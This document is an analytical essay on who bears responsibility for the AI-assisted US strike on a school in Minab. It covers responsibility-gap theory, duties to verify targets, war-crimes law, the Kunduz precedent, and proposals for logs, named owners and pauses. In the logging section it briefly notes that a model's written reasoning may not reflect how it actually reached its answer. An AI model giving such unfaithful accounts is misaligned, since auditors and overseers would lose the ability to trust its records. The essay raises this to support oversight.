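The *responsibility gap* is a newer idea about machines. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when machines learn their own behaviour, the people around them may have too little control over it to be responsible for what happens. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a gap more exactly as a situation in which a machine's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anybody for what the machine did.

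Maven fits that definition poorly, because a person approves each strike. Königs treats the problem of many hands as separate, and it describes Minab better. The problem can also arise without AI, as it did in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Software can make it worse by adding people who never see the target, such as the engineer who sets a cut-off.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers. A reviewer with 20 seconds per file is in this position. If investigators punish the reviewer and never ask who set the workload, they blame someone who had little control, and whoever set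 the workload does not answer for it.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

The argument for a gap can be written in three lines:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have known about it.
2. When many people and programs share a decision, nobody has enough of both.
3. So nobody is to blame.

Kiener (2025) calls the two requirements in the first line the control condition and the epistemic (knowledge) condition. Most people accept some version of them. For example, we don't blame a driver whose brakes somebody else has cut. The epistemic condition has to be that the person *could* have known, because otherwise a driver who shuts her eyes would have an excuse.

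The second line of argument is much weaker, because control does not shrink as a decision chain gets longer. Any one refusal stops the strike, so the DIA, a reviewer, a lawyer or the commander could each have saved the school alone. If two lifeguards both go home early and a swimmer drowns, neither is excused because the other should also have been there. The case for a gap therefore depends mainly on the argument about knowledge.

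Königs gives the example of an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle, makes no effort to anticipate its risks, and sends it out, where it injures bystanders. She could not predict what it would do, but she is still to blame because she was careless. So a responsibility gap can arise only where everyone took reasonable care, and people who believe in such gaps have to show when that happens and why the machine's autonomy then excuses the people involved. Königs accepts that gaps may occur, but he thinks that nobody has properly described when they do and that they would not be very worrying.

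Others go further. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard rejects the assumption, which he finds among both pessimists and optimists about AI, that the technology creates a gap at all. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also concludes that autonomous AI does not cause one. Kiener thinks the problem is instead an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. That seems closer to what happened at Minab, but an investigator still has to decide what each person did wrong.

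Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the responsibility gap is a set of problems. This helps explain why the two sides are often arguing about different things. A philosopher may be right that somebody at Minab was to blame, even though the families still don't know who it was and have no explanation.

### Five candidates at Minab

The table sets out what each of five people or bodies could have done about the school, using the public accounts of the strike.

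| Who | Could have | Could have known | Best excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner (the DIA) | Corrected the label | That the building had changed, from satellite pictures | Iran's navy was a low priority |
| Software maker | Shown the age of each record and flagged old ones | That US target records were often out of date | The military may never have asked |
| Reviewer | Sent the file back | Whatever newer pictures showed | Little time, and an official label |
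| Lawyer | Advised against the strike | How old the intelligence was, by asking | Lawyers work from facts that others supply |
| Approving commander | Refused, or ordered vetting | The same, by asking | Nothing in the file suggested a school |

The DIA, which owned the data, has the weakest excuse, since it was responsible for keeping the record accurate and had about ten years to correct it. But the DIA has thousands of employees. A manager may have assigned the clerk who never updated the entry to work on North Korea instead. It would be a poor result if the only person punished were the analyst who noticed the school but put the note in the wrong tool.

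The software maker's share of responsibility depends on whether Maven recommended the building or only displayed it, which outsiders still do not know. If Maven recommended it without indicating how old the record was, its designers contributed to the error, and so did any official who saw that design and accepted it. Either way, the Aegis case suggests that a lawsuit against the company would have little chance in an American court.

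The Pentagon has not released the facts needed to judge the reviewer. The reviewer was careless not to check recent pictures if they had half an hour and the pictures were one click away. But if they had several hundred files to clear before morning, they had an excuse, and the blame shifts to whoever assigned that many.

The lawyer and the commander knew the least about the building, but both could have asked how old the pictures were. Failing to ask was a small failure compared with the harm. It is more serious if they knew that files often arrived without dates and had stopped asking.

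All five people might have at least a partly fair excuse, but someone also chose the arrangement in which they could each behave tolerably and still destroy a school.

### Blaming the people who set up the process

Those who put a targeting system into service cannot know which file will be wrong, but they can know that some will be. Suppose only one target file in 10,000 has an error as bad as Minab's, and that the errors are independent. Over 13,000 targets, the chance of at least one is

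1 − 0.9999^13,000 ≈ 0.73

So a campaign of that size would more likely than not include such a strike, even with records far better than anyone has claimed for the US military. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had also warned in 2020 about problems with the target database. The campaign's planners therefore met the knowledge condition for errors in general, though not for this school.

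Knowing that some bombs will hit the wrong place cannot be enough for blame, because every general who has ordered a bombing campaign knew that. Blame depends on whether the planners left out precautions that would have been easy to take, such as showing a picture's date on the screen. Connecting two old databases may not have been so easy.

There is also the practical objection that "whoever fielded the system" covers officials in several administrations, the officers who wrote the rule that made vetting optional, and the people who signed the software contracts, so the problem of many hands reappears one level up. It is a smaller problem there, because senior officials usually sign their decisions. It is much easier for an investigator to find out who cut the office updating the no-strike lists than who failed to read a note in 2019.

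### The duty to verify a target

The main legal rule on checking targets is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to check, as far as is feasible, that the target is not civilian. The United States is not a party to the treaty. But Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross lists the rule on precautions as customary law, which applies in all armed conflicts, and that the United States does not dispute this.

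The wording affects which of the five candidates hold the duty. A commander decides on an attack and targeting officers plan it. An employee who maintains a database for many users is not obviously doing either, and a contractor's engineer is even further removed from both. The duty therefore falls mainly on the people who receive a mistake rather than those who made it. Orenstein reads US doctrine similarly in *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security in March 2026. The DIA supports the process, but Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the commander all share the duty to verify.

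What is "feasible" depends on the time, resources and conditions. Orenstein finds it hard to see how the strike met the standard, since the target was a fixed site and unclassified satellite pictures showed its conversion. A rough calculation supports this. If comparing an old picture with a new one takes 20 minutes, 28 analysts could check 1,000 first-day targets in one 12-hour shift. The 20-minute figure is invented, and some sites would take longer, but the planners had far more than one shift.

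No commander can verify everything in person, so the law has to allow some reliance on other people's work. Orenstein explains that the United States treats an attack as lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was military. Relying on a DIA label may be reasonable for a bunker photographed last week but unreasonable for a building in a town last photographed seven years ago. An officer who did not know the picture's age would have to explain why it was reasonable to go ahead without asking.

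AI gives officers another thing to rely on. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that if a military uses AI to support targeting, the duty to verify must also cover the AI's accuracy and reliability. Orenstein worries that software may make an old classification look carefully analyzed when it wasn't. If officers assume that Maven compares old labels with new pictures, somebody needs to have confirmed that it does.

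On these grounds, Opinio Juris concludes that the attack almost certainly violated the rule on precautions. Orenstein treats a failure to verify as a separate breach from hitting a civilian building. Both analyses focus on whether anyone checked the building, but they differ over proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive. Opinio Juris argues that this rule has no role when the whole attack rests on a mistake. Orenstein thinks the planners' estimate might have satisfied it on paper, but only because they started from a false premise.

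Orenstein also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles, because early accounts said the principal had time to move pupils to a prayer room after the first one. Airwars later testified that the first two missiles hit less than a minute apart. If that is right, nobody could have reassessed the target between them, and the decision to examine is the earlier choice to aim several missiles at the building.

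### From a breach of the law to a crime

A state can break the law of war without any individual committing a crime. The latest major analysis of Minab treats the two separately. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines the evidence on whether the strike violated international humanitarian law, and *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, published a day later, takes up US accountability. The separation is useful because under international law a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. The United States could owe reparations for Minab even if every officer involved had an excuse.

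It is much harder to hold individuals liable. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. The United States is not a party, but many of its allies are. Orenstein concludes that an error based on stale records falls well short of that crime if nobody involved knew the building was a school. The US war crimes statute is no easier to apply, since it covers murder and intentional injury and excludes collateral damage.

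The UN fact-finding mission on Iran chose a different charge. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to World Socialist Web Site's *UN report finds “reasonable grounds” for US war crimes in missile strike* (2026). Some specialists were not persuaded. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) states its criticism in its title, and Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

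Much of this argument is about recklessness. A negligent officer fails to see a risk she should have seen, while a reckless one sees it and goes ahead anyway. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) argues that the attack may still be criminal if it resulted from recklessness. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* adds that failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. An officer who never thought about the age of the pictures is therefore in a different position from one who saw "2019" on the screen and approved the strike. Which of these happened is a question of fact that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation may be able to answer. *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026)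 argues more generally that this law cannot give the public the quick clarity it wants after civilians die.

*Command responsibility* is the rule that makes superiors criminally liable for subordinates' crimes they failed to prevent or punish. Orenstein thinks it is unlikely to apply at Minab, because a superior must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, that is the test for civilian superiors, while military commanders can be liable if they *should* have known. But the rule would probably still not apply, because it also requires that subordinates committed a crime, and they did not if none of them had the necessary intent.

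That leaves military discipline, where Orenstein's preferred route is Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to show that a person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, either negligently or on purpose. The prosecutor would not have to prove intent to hit a school. This charge fits what the public knows about Minab better than any war crime does, but by Orenstein's account it applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian at the DIA or an engineer at a software company. The prosecutor would also have to connect the failure to a particular person, which is difficult if no record shows who last looked at the file.

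### Kunduz and the discipline of earlier strikes

Judging whether AI makes it harder to hold people to account requires knowing how hard it was before. On 3 October 2015 a US gunship fired on a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a different building, which Taliban fighters had reportedly taken over. The coordinates they had received led their sensors to an open field, so they picked a nearby building that seemed to fit the description. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without the list. Their headquarters had the list and received the coordinates of the building they were about to hit, but nobody there realised in time that it was the hospital.

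Central Command published its investigation just under seven months later. It disciplined 16 people, including a general, with penalties ranging from counselling and letters of reprimand to removal from command. Nobody faced a criminal trial. The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but General Joseph Votel, then the head of Central Command, said this was not a war crime because the mistakes were unintentional. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA, which had supplied bad target data, dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

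Many critics thought the Kunduz penalties far too light, and by that standard there was almost no criminal accountability for AI to take away. But investigators could at least identify the people behind each error, such as who sent the aircraft up without the no-strike list and who picked the building. If part of the work had been a model's ranking or summary, they would also have needed to know which version produced it, from which records, and who decided to rely on it.

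The comparison with Minab is incomplete because the Pentagon has not published its findings. In June, Amnesty International USA complained in *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) that US authorities had not said why the strike happened or who was responsible. In a July letter to Washington, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026), six UN human rights experts raised the duty to investigate attacks with civilian casualties.

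Orenstein writes that the law demands a thorough, independent and public investigation. The duty to investigate is well established in customary law and the Pentagon's own rules. It is less clear that a state must also publish the result, since the customary rule Orenstein cites is about investigating war crimes and prosecuting suspects. A secret investigation could lead to proper discipline and still leave the public without an account of what happened.

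### Named owners and logs

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon name a specific person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. This would prevent everyone from blaming someone else. But it could also make the named person an official "crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent, especially if that person is a captain on the night shift.

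Making one person responsible for each step would be fairer. In the warehouse case, one person would answer for the age of the record, another for whether the summary matched the pictures, and another for the decision to skip vetting. Each would need the means to do the job, including the right to hold the file back. If a headquarters gave someone this responsibility along with 400 files a night, it would only be choosing whom to blame for mistakes. Even with adequate means, making someone responsible may not improve the checking by itself, as the mixed results of the accountability experiments suggest.

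*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether a person could close a responsibility gap simply by declaring that they take responsibility. Much of this seems possible for accountability. A general can promise to explain any failure, resign over it and see that the victims' families receive compensation. But her promise does not make her blameworthy for a later failure, because it does not make her careless. It can give her a strong reason to find out how old the records are before a failure occurs.

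Owners are of little use without logs that show who changed what. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep logs and readable records of a model's reasoning so that others can audit the output. A useful log for the warehouse would show the date of each picture, the version of the model, what the model left out, which pictures the reviewer opened, and who changed "possible rockets" to "rockets probable". At Minab, a log could show whether Maven recommended the building or only displayed it. After the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, Central Command said it had no way of knowing whether AI had helped find the target, which a single field in a log would have recorded.

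Logs record what people click but not whether they are paying attention. The students who checked circuit boards after the robot missed faults even though they had uncovered nearly the whole of each board. A model's written reasoning may also not reflect how it reached its answer, which is why Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to buy only systems whose reasoning records are faithful. People may also write log entries to protect themselves if they expect the log to be used against them. The US Air Force addresses a similar problem after crashes by running a confidential safety investigation and a separate one that it can make public. Targeting errors might need the same two investigations, though the confidential one would not help victims' families.

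### A required pause after grave harm

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) wants Congress to require that, when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the AI system be suspended from comparable missions until an independent review has examined the data and the approvals. The government would also have to explain the system's role publicly. He borrows the idea from software engineering, where some companies stop releasing new features once a service has failed too often.

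His rule is stricter than that model, because those companies keep the existing service running. Hudson cites reporting that Maven supported almost all the US strikes on Iran. Suspending it might have stopped most of the campaign, or pushed staff back to manual methods they no longer practised. If they made more errors working manually, people could have died as a result of the pause.

A narrower pause would be easier to defend. By 11 March, when newspapers reported the preliminary finding about outdated data, US forces had struck about 5,500 targets, and they went on to strike another 7,500. A rule could have delayed only strikes on buildings with old images, until someone had checked new ones. Waiting would have done little harm, since buildings don't move, and it would have addressed the error that officials already suspected.

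Pausing a commander's operations after a finding of civilian harm would also give the commander a reason not to find any, and US forces already confirm far fewer civilian deaths than outside groups count. An enemy would have a reason to invent such harm. Someone outside the command would therefore have to decide whether the evidence was credible, and quickly enough for the pause to matter. Hudson notes that the Red Cross has recommended the milder steps of reviewing operations afterwards and retesting or suspending an AI system when doubts arise about its safety, reliability or legality.

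### Who would enforce the rules

All these remedies need staff. In October 2026 the GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for the safe and lawful use of AI. The review describes three offices with a significant role in the programme, all under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. One of them, the Responsible AI Division, was authorised to fill ten positions and had filled three by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, among others). Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

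The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four parts of the department told the GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during that time. The council has met since then but still has no charter, and the GAO thinks it could lapse again. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished.

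The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February, or 126 for each filled position in the division. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the services and agencies do much of the work themselves, so the GAO asked ten of them about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that nine had set up oversight bodies or were doing so. But four said that no requirement for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output. Bot Mutiny adds that the Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified networks, where much targeting happens, and that the Air Force complained that it could not see inside suppliers' models.

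The GAO itself says that ten systems are too few to describe the whole department. Its review did not examine Minab, and the Responsible AI Division does not approve strikes, so a full staff might have made no difference to what happened at the school. The findings are better evidence about whether the department could carry out the remedies, because a department that left seven of ten such posts empty would have trouble auditing the logs of a system with over 100,000 users.

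A Senate committee requested the GAO review. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a letter in which Democratic lawmakers told defence officials that the Pentagon had prioritised adopting AI over governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that materially influence target development, weapon matching and recommendations to strike. That would cover mid-chain AI, which the directive on autonomous weapons largely leaves out. However, Hudson points out that the bill includes no automatic pause and no guarantee of a public explanation.

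The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI first" force and for models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military use. A buyer who refuses a supplier's restrictions has a weaker case for blaming the supplier when something goes wrong. The GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email, but neither has a completion date.
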